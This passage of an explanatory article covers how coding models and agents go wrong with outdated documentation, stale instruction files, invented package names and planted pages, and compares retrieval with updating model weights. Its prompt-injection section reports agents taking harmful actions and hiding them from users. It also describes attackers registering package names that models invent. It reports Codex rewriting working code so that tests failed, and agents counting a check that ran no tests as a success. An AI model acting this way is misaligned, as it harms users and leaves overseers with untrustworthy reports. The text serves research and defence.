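An accurate page can still produce a wrong result if it describes another version of the library. pandas 3.0, released in January 2026, changed how the library stores dates. Earlier versions counted time in nanoseconds, while version 3.0 normally uses microseconds for dates that it reads from text. A tutorial for pandas 2 might convert a date to seconds since the start of 1970, a common way for computers to record time:

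```python
times = pd.to_datetime(["2024-03-22 11:36"])
seconds = times.astype("int64") // 10**9
```

In pandas 2 this gives 1,711,107,360, which is correct. In pandas 3 it gives 1,711,107, which falls on 20 January 1970. The function has the same name and accepts the same input in both versions, and the code runs without an error. The maintainers warn about the factor of 1,000 in *What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)*, but the old tutorials are still online.

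A page about pandas 3.0 can also be out of date. Given a number of seconds instead of text, `to_datetime` stored the result in nanoseconds in pandas 2 and in seconds in 3.0. It now uses microseconds, according to pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0 (October 22, 2026)*.

Other pages are wrong because nobody updated them. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are a common example. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories (project folders with their history) in which 73.8% of such files never changed after their first version. In another survey, a program checked 356 public repositories and found that instruction files in 23.0% of them referred to code that seemed to no longer exist.

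New pages written by language models can repeat old mistakes. If an older model writes a new tutorial that uses `load_gauge`, a search engine might rank it above older pages because it is recent. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes how such text can dominate search results and make the sources behind them less varied. Ten tutorials may then agree only because they all repeat one model's error.

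Finally, an attacker can write a page specifically to mislead a model.

### How often models drop a correct answer

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one in which they had changed the answer. When its first answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time, so ignoring documents would have lost those corrections.

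The models were more likely to reject a retrieved value that was far from the truth, and more likely to accept one when they had been unsure of their own answer. Neither tendency helps much with a renamed function, because `load_gauge` and `read_gauge` look equally plausible.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) distinguishes false passages from true ones that don't apply to the question. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. A true but inapplicable passage would give the 2016 figure, labelled as 2016, while a false passage would present that figure as the one for 2015. Six open models answered 959 multiple-choice questions of this kind. The table shows how often they switched from a correct answer to the wrong one that the passage supported.

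| Passages supplied | True, but for another case | False |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misleading passage only | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading and correct passages | 0.9% | 21.0% |

When both passages were present, their order mattered mainly for false passages, which misled the models 38.1% of the time when they came first and 3.9% of the time when they came second.

Of the passages tested, the inapplicable ones most resemble documentation for another version. The 29.3% figure may be too low for real tutorials, because every passage in the test stated which case it covered and many tutorials don't name a version. Even with the case stated, the models recognised only 62.4% of these passages as inapplicable when asked directly. When they recognised one, they still chose its answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, mainly because they chose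 "insufficient information" more often, but it also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present. Current commercial models would probably do better, because the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters and all six had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found a similar weakness in three small models. When the models were given a misleading passage, 59.6% of their answers repeated the false name planted in it, and only 4.3% gave the correct name from memory.

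A page that states something wrong and then corrects it can also make a model more likely to give the wrong answer. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested models on texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Compared with a control, the first statement raised the odds of "Thursday" by a factor of roughly 2 to 10 in eight of nine models. This doesn't mean that the models usually answered "Thursday", because the correction can have a larger effect. Still, maintainers have a reason to put the new name in every example instead of adding a note below the old examples.

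The best evidence on documentation comes from Chen and colleagues' study of less common Python libraries, which also tested pages with deliberate mistakes. A wrong function name in the example code lowered success by 37% for GPT-4o mini and for the smaller of two Qwen models, but by only 5% for the larger one. The same mistake in the written description lowered success by 3% to 8%, so the examples had more influence on the weaker models. With pandas, which was familiar to the models, the wrong name in the examples lowered GPT-4o mini's success by just 1%. The models seem to have corrected the page from memory, which is hardest for new and unfamiliar libraries, where they need the documentation most.

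### Outdated instructions inside a project

An agent can also follow an outdated file even when the correct information is in the code beside it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For instance, the file might specify `print` while every module used Python's logging tools. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, 90.1% of their choices followed the file.

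Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

The researchers attribute this to the agent's software, which presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and to developers training models to prioritize instructions. They tested this by adding a sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over conflicting documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every test passed. However, a file that conflicts with the code isn't always outdated. A team may write down a new convention before converting its old code, and the added sentence would then make the agent ignore the new convention.

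Outdated instructions can also waste work without affecting the final code. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real examples. In one, the instruction file for pyflow, a tool that analyses code, gave a command for running tests in a folder that the maintainers had since moved. The command found no tests, but agents often piped its output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines, and the system reported success because `tail` had worked. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the old command, its first check of the repair ran no tests.

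The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. Sonnet made about two more tool calls than it did with a corrected command, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no extra effort in the other two examples. But no agent corrected the file in any of the three examples, so every later session can run into the same problem.

### Invented packages

Programmers install most libraries as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and does little harm. But anyone can register an unused name for free, so an attacker can put harmful code under a name that models often invent. The next person who follows the model's advice will then install that code. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the name "slopsquatting" for this attack to a conversation in April 2025.

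*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of packages they mentioned that did not exist when they answered ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4 mini. A 2024 study had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new test, was 4.80%, so open models have improved much more than commercial ones.

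These rates depend on careful counting. A Python program that contains `import cv2` is correct, although the package to install is called `opencv-python`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such names as invented. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, more than half of them one character away from a real package. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. Such attacks seem rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

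Churilov tested models without search. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* found that coding agents with live web search invent fewer package names. Small models that people run on their own computers can invent them much more often. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) measured rates of up to 10% on routine coding but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke invented names.

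Checking that a package exists is a defence only until an attacker registers the name. Raj and Sahu therefore add a program that estimates the risk from the name and the registry's information about the package. A simpler precaution is to copy the package name from the library's official site.

### Planted text and prompt injection

Some planted text contains instructions instead of false facts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that in indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a database record. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation. If the attack works, the agent treats the text as a request and acts on it.

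*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. All the models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The models' family and training affected these rates more than their general ability did. Participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so a typical real attempt may be less likely to work. But attackers can try many times. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

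Developers train models to rank instructions above text from tools, partly as a defence against such attacks. The same ranking makes agents follow an outdated AGENTS.md file, and it does little to protect against false facts. An agent that reads documentation is supposed to use the function and package names it finds there, so a page can lead it to a harmful package without containing any instructions.

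Search systems can filter out some planted pages. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, BM25 let through about 19% of the harmful content, and ranking by a language model let through less. Since no filter catches everything, it also makes sense to limit an agent's permissions. An agent that can't read passwords or install packages without approval can do less damage if an attack succeeds.

### Checks from weakest to strongest

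The easiest check is to look at a page's source and date. An agent that finds pandas 3 installed should distrust a tutorial from 2024, and it could learn what changed from the maintainers' release notes. But many pages have no date, a recent page may describe an old version, and official documentation contains mistakes too.

Next, the agent can compare the call with the function's signature (its name and parameters) in the installed package. This catches `load_gauge`, misspelled names and invented parameters. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) automates such a check for Android with a table of every public class and method. Comparing signatures can't detect the pandas error, because `to_datetime` exists in both versions and accepts the same input.

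A type checker goes further by following values through the program without running it. For example, it can detect that a function returns a list where the next line needs a number. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested two Python type checkers and a check built from library documentation on code from six older models. The tools found 14% to 85% of the errors involving non-existent library features or wrong data types, depending on the model and the set of problems.

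The higher figures are overstated. In a sample from one set of problems, the type checkers flagged 56.7% of the errors but only 37.6% for the right reason. Even ideal tools of this kind could catch an estimated 48.5% to 77% of errors at most, depending on the set. They would miss the pandas error because both versions turn text into dates and dates into whole numbers.

Software can also enforce type rules while a model writes code, by rejecting any token that would break them. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) found that this improved the code of models with 2 to 34 billion parameters.

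In languages such as Java and Rust, the compiler checks types and confirms that the program fits the libraries it uses, but it misses changes in behaviour. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) describes a Java library whose maintainer simplified the code that turned an array into a list. Programs that used the library still compiled, but the new list had a fixed size, so adding an item would fail at run time. Python's compilation step checks little more than syntax and would accept the pandas code.

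Code that runs without an error can still give the wrong answer. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had another model use a type checker's reports to repair programs that Claude 3 had written for one set of problems. The share of programs that ran rose from 73.1% to 80.3%, but the share that gave the right answer rose only from 42.7% to 44.3%.

Tests are the first of these checks that can catch the pandas error, and only if they check for the correct value. A test that expects 1,711,107,360 fails in pandas 3, but one that only checks whether the result is a whole number passes in both versions. If the model writes the test after reading the same bad tutorial, it may use the wrong result as the expected one. Someone also has to confirm that the tests ran.

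A failed test doesn't always show where the problem is. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real projects in *Who Broke Me?* that stopped working because an updated library behaved differently. One chatbot plugin used a function from the JavaScript library lodash to pick three random cafés. After a lodash update, the same call returned only one. Six tests failed, but their error messages named only the test file.

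Two inexpensive models that tried to repair these projects read nothing about the updated library in 61% and 83% of their runs. Having an agent search changelogs and other records for the cause didn't reliably help. The average success rate fell from 49.7% to 38.0% with one model and rose from 60.0% to 61.7% with the other. The researchers examined some of the first model's failed runs and found that about half had used most of their allowance on searching. The records may also be incomplete. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that documentation mentioned only 27.7% of such changes.

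Comparing results with a reference implementation worked better. The researchers ran each failing test with the old and new library versions, looked for calls that returned different values, and gave the agent the relevant changes in the library's code. Success rose to 58.0% and 67.3%. For the pandas code, the same comparison would show two results that differ by a factor of 1,000, and Python's own date functions could confirm which is right.

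Comparison can also find mistakes in code that passes its tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared models' repairs to Python projects with the developers' own. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 68 of the 877 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. New tests designed to expose differences between the models' repairs and the developers' flagged 260 of the 877, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed.

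However, a repair that differs from the reference may still be correct. When the researchers examined 77 of the flagged repairs by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The reference may contain a bug, or several results may be acceptable. A completely new program often has no reference to compare it with.

### Why fields without cheap tests gain less

The earlier rule for deciding when to search included the chance $h$ that a lookup spoils a correct answer. A test reduces this harm. If it catches a share $v$ of the spoiled answers, and the model then goes back to its original answer, a lookup changes accuracy by

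$$p\,s-(1-p)\,h\,(1-v)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer from memory is wrong and $s$ is the chance that the lookup corrects it. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time from memory. A search finds a correct page 80% of the time, and that page fixes 90% of wrong answers. Otherwise the search finds a false page, which spoils 75% of correct answers, about the rate in MisleadQA. Then $s$ is 0.72 and $h$ is 0.15. Without a test, searching lowers accuracy from 90% to about 84%. With a test that catches 90% of the spoiled answers, it raises accuracy to about 96%.

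Better sources make tests less important. If only 5% of searches found a false page, searching would raise accuracy to about 95% without a test and 98% with one.

Programmers can often run such a test in seconds, but a doctor can't safely test a maximum dose on a patient. In one ClashEval question, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, was 30 milligrams. GPT-4o answered 20 without a document and 30 with the correct one. It answered 20 again when the document was altered to say 300, but 45 when the document said 45. The smaller error was more dangerous because it looked plausible, and no quick test would have exposed it.

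In such fields, the usual substitute is a second source. It helps only if it is independent of the first, which is hard to confirm when many pages copy one another or were generated by the same model.

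## Updating the model instead of looking things up

Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has to find the right page again for every task, and any search can fail. The alternative is to train the new information into the weights. A model that had thoroughly learned `read_gauge` would write it without searching.

### Continued pretraining on recent text

In continued pretraining, the developer trains the model further to predict the next token in recent documentation, release notes and code, usually allowing all its weights to change. This suits a large batch of technical changes, but it teaches the model to continue the new text, not necessarily to use what the text describes.

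*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) tested the difference on a small scale. GPT-4 invented 161 changes to 54 Python functions, such as an option to make a sorting function sort in reverse, and wrote 670 programming tasks that require them. No model could have seen these changes in training. A solution counted only if it passed every test with the changed function and failed at least one with the original, so it had to rely on the change. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of three open models solved on the first attempt, with one change at a time.

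| How the model received the change | CodeLlama 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not at all | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Description in the prompt | 6.7 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Continued pretraining on the description | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on solved tasks | 22.9 | 27.7 | 29.4 |

Continued pretraining on the description had almost no effect, although the same description helped all three models when it was in the prompt. The training also lowered their scores on ordinary programming exercises by 9 to 11 points. It likely didn't help because training on a manual makes the manual's sentences more likely to follow one another. A user's request to open a tide file isn't in the `tidelog` manual, so the probability of `read_gauge` after that request may barely change.

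*In-Cell Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with a real library, cyclopts. Researchers trained small models on three listings of the parameters of each of 67 functions and classes. The models memorised the listings, but on questions such as the name of a function's second parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters was right only 2.7% of the time. Training did help in a test that compared the probabilities of candidate names, where models ranked the right one first in 29% to 38% of cases, up from 14% to 19%. In the same kind of test on Python's standard library, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 25.0% to 17.9%.

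Commercial pretraining should work better, because a new function then appears in many kinds of text, including working code.

### Fine-tuning on examples of the change

Liu, Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned three models on two solved tasks for each change, repeated once, mixed with two tasks about a different change. All three models then solved more than twice as many tasks as they did with a description of the change in the prompt. But DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's score on ordinary exercises fell from 67.1% to 37.3%, and CodeLlama's from 39.8% to 17.0%, a kind of loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The older DeepSeek-Coder's score rose slightly.

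These experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, $r$ is their shorter dimension, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With $r$ = 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 64,000, or 0.4% as many. Developers can store this addition, called an adapter, as a separate file and remove it from the model later.

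In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) used real API changes. They compared versions of six Python libraries from around January 2023 with later versions and found about 6,000 APIs whose parameters had changed. They kept the 220 for which they found at least 15 usable calls in public projects. They then had DeepSeek-V3 write an old and a new form of each call, and used ten pairs per API for training and five for testing.

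In one test, models filled in the parameters of a call, and the researchers scored the text from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the expected call. Five open models scored 6 to 8 before training and 12 to 32 afterwards, depending on the model and method. GPT-4o scored 15 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19 without extra training. Qwen2.5 7B scored 18 after ordinary fine-tuning on the new calls, and 24 to 25 with three methods that train the model to prefer the new call over the old one.

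Text matching is a crude measure because a correct call with different values loses points, and an outdated call can still match much of the text. The multiple-choice test is easier to interpret, but its results are less encouraging. Qwen2.5 7B picked the correct call from four options 28.5% of the time before training and at most 33.7% afterwards. Guessing would give 25%.

The updated models mostly kept their general ability. Scores on standard programming exercises fell by more than a tenth in only four of the 25 combinations of model and method. In a further experiment with 32 APIs, ten examples of each API were enough, and using 50 added little.

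### Reinforcement learning on changed APIs

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each task, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used this to teach models to update code when given a description of the change. They collected about 2,000 examples from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. GPT-4 wrote equivalent code for the old and new versions, and experts checked it. During training, the model received the old code and the description and had to write the new code. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, it earned

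$$R = \begin{cases} 3.5\,s - 1.5 & \text{if the code is valid Python}\\ -2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of its code to the expected code, from 0 to 1. A perfect answer earns 2. A program with $s$ = 0.95 still earns about 1.8, even if its one mistake is leaving `load_gauge` in place. The training can still favour the correct program because it compares attempts at the same task. Rewarding only exact matches worked less well, probably because all eight attempts often failed and earned the same reward.

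The test was a corrected version of CodeUpdateArena, with each change described in the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score from 67.3% to 78.7%, slightly above the 75.7% that the 32B version scored without this training. Fine-tuning on the same data raised the 7B model's score only to 69.4%. It also lowered the score on general exercises by more than 11 points, compared with 2.4 for reinforcement learning.

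ReCode therefore made the model more likely to follow a page that describes a change, which is the factor $K$ from the discussion of context-memory conflicts, rather than storing the tested changes in the weights. The size of this increase is uncertain because the scores seem to count every program that passed the tests, whether or not it used the changed function. In the original CodeUpdateArena study, GPT-4 passed the tests on 54.1% of tasks without any description of the change, but relied on the change in only 2.7%.

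### Editing selected weights

Model editing is meant to change one piece of knowledge without affecting the rest. The input can be as little as one prompt and its desired completion. Some methods, such as MEMIT, change the weights in a few layers that seem to store the fact. Others, such as GRACE, leave the weights unchanged and add a store of corrections that apply to similar prompts.

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, using more than 3,000 cases in which a model had completed real code with a deprecated function. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The first three columns of figures show how often the model wrote the new function's name, and the last shows how often its choice of function stayed the same on unrelated code.

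| Method | Edited prompt | Same code, reworded | Other code needing the function | Unrelated code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No editing | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

With GRACE, the model learned the edited prompt but did not apply the change to other code. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, carried the change over to other code but altered about half of the model's unrelated completions. The researchers' own version, AdaLoRA-L, prevented most of this damage by not editing the layers that matter for every function. Each edit took about four seconds.

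ReplaceAPI checks the finished code against a list of deprecated functions, swaps in the new name, and has the model continue from there, all without editing the model. Lin and colleagues object that this adds delay and fixes only the name. In their tests, AdaLoRA-L got the parameters right more often on the edited prompts and their rewordings. On other code, which is closer to real use, ReplaceAPI reproduced the whole correct line more often than AdaLoRA-L with all three models (22.8% against 21.4% for Qwen), so for simple renames a lookup table was at least as good as editing the weights.

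Edits can also interfere with one another. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods with 140 invented changes, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple`. After a single edit by one of the three best methods, the models used the changed function correctly in at least one of five attempts on only 13% to 19% of the problems they had previously solved with the original function. On another 19% to 31%, they passed the tests by avoiding the function. When the researchers applied edits one after another, success rates for most combinations of model and method fell to nearly zero, even on problems that involved no changed function. This is a serious limitation, since the researchers count 200 API changes between pandas 1.0 and 1.5 alone.

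### Training and documentation on the same tasks

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *NovelAPIBench*. They collected functions that Python libraries had added or changed since December 2023, and kept tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed three times without documentation. They then trained the model on some functions and tested it on 348 tasks about other functions. RAFT is a form of fine-tuning that puts documents in the prompt during training.

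| Training | Solved without documentation | Solved with documentation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| MEMIT | 1.7% | 72.1% |
| GRACE | 0.3% | 70.1% |

The scores in the left column are low partly because the experiment used tasks the model had failed and training that didn't cover the tested functions. In a second experiment, which was a fairer test of training, the model practised on two tasks for each function and then attempted a third. Without documentation, it solved 1.9% of the new tasks after ordinary fine-tuning and 19.5% after a longer run at a higher learning rate. After the longer run it also solved 97.4% of the training tasks, so it had mostly learned particular solutions. With documentation and no fine-tuning, the model solved 65.6% of the new tasks.

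Real retrieval would reduce that lead, because the researchers supplied exactly the right documentation. Searching for the documentation lowered the untrained model's score from 71.4% to 51.0% on the full set of 1,670 tasks. Even when the search found the right function, the score was 6.4 points lower on the tasks compared, perhaps because the results were incomplete or included other functions.

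CodeUpdateArena found the opposite: fine-tuning worked better than documentation. This is most likely because the models were trained on worked examples, while the documentation in the prompts had only a description. In NovelAPIBench, models solved 67.2% of tasks when given only worked examples, compared with 3.2% when given a written explanation of how the function works. CodeUpdateArena also trained for one change at a time, which avoids interference.

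### Compressing documents into adapters

A more recent approach produces an adapter from a document without a separate training run for each one. It builds on context distillation, which trains a model without a page to give the same answers as it would with the page. For a request $x$, page $z$ and answer $y$, the training minimises

$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big)$$

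where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If it reached zero for every request, the page would be unnecessary.

Doing this separately for each document is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a second network that reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter in less than a second. On a reading test, a small model with the adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did with the text in its context. That may be too low for programming, where one wrong letter in a name can break a program. For a document of 128,000 tokens, however, the model needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, compared with more than 12 gigabytes for reading the document directly.

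*Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) did the same for whole software projects. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to fill in the expected values in tests from projects it had not seen in training. It got 45.7% right unaided, 47.6% with retrieved code, 51.4% with fine-tuning, 54.1% with fine-tuning and retrieval, and 63.8% with a generated adapter. Fine-tuning also gives the model practice at this kind of task, so practice explains only part of the adapter's gain. The system first reduces each project to 2,048 numbers, which can hardly record every function name, so the adapter may mainly capture the project's conventions.

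An adapter made from one snapshot of a project's code goes out of date as the code changes. A second version of Code2LoRA updates the adapter after each change. It scored 60.3% on tasks taken from projects' histories, 5.2 percentage points more than a single adapter shared by all projects. The adapter generator also depends on the model it was trained for. *Internalizer* (2026) makes most of the generator independent of the model, so developers can move it to a new model with little extra work.

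### Delay, cost and versions

An agent can read a documentation page as soon as the maintainers publish it. Updating the model takes longer, because even a four-second edit requires somebody to write examples first and check the model for damage afterwards. Examples are scarcest when a function is new. CodeSync could find enough examples for less than 4% of the changes it detected.

Training can cost less per use than adding documentation to each request. Suppose a documentation page adds 2,000 tokens to every request. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, that costs one cent per request, so a $50 training run would pay for itself after 5,000 requests if the library didn't change before then. Training could make sense for a company whose programmers use one stable internal library all day, but it would make little sense for a library that someone uses twice a year.

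Retrieved information is also easier to trace than knowledge in the weights, which carries no record of its source. If an agent takes `read_gauge` from a page, a programmer can open the page and check which version it describes.

Training is particularly weak at supporting several versions of a library. CodeSync trains models to prefer the new call, and the editing study counts the new call as correct, but a project that still uses `tidelog` 2 needs the old one. The editing study's check on unrelated code excludes both the old and the new function, so it can't detect this harm. Separate adapters for each version would help, but a project that uses five libraries, each with four versions in use, could need any of 1,024 combinations. With retrieval, the agent only has to open the manuals for the five versions the project uses.

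Training does have the hard-to-replace advantage of giving a model some idea that a method exists, which it needs before it can search for that method, as with the harbour engineer who needed the term "sliding window". Recent training data could give a model a vague memory that `tidelog` had changed, which might be enough to prompt a search even if the model couldn't recall the new name. The cyclopts results make this plausible, since those models learned to favour the right parameter names before they could state them. None of these studies tested whether such partial knowledge leads to more searches.

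### Combining the two

The best results in NovelAPIBench came from combining training with documentation in the prompt. Given the documentation, the model trained with RAFT solved 69 of the 100 tasks that the untrained model had failed, and failed 20 of the 248 it had solved. The untrained model ignored the documented function and wrote its own version in 6.9% of tasks, which fell to 0.3% after training. Training on the tested functions themselves added little when the documentation was provided. A model trained on them solved 74.6% of the tasks, compared with 73.1% for one trained on other functions, a difference that could be due to chance.

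This suggests using training to teach skills that stay useful when a library changes, such as following a description of a new function, and using documentation to supply names and parameters. This approach also avoids teaching the model one version at the expense of another. When `tidelog` 4.0 comes out, the maintainers would only need to publish a new page, preferably with examples, and the model could use it that day without retraining.
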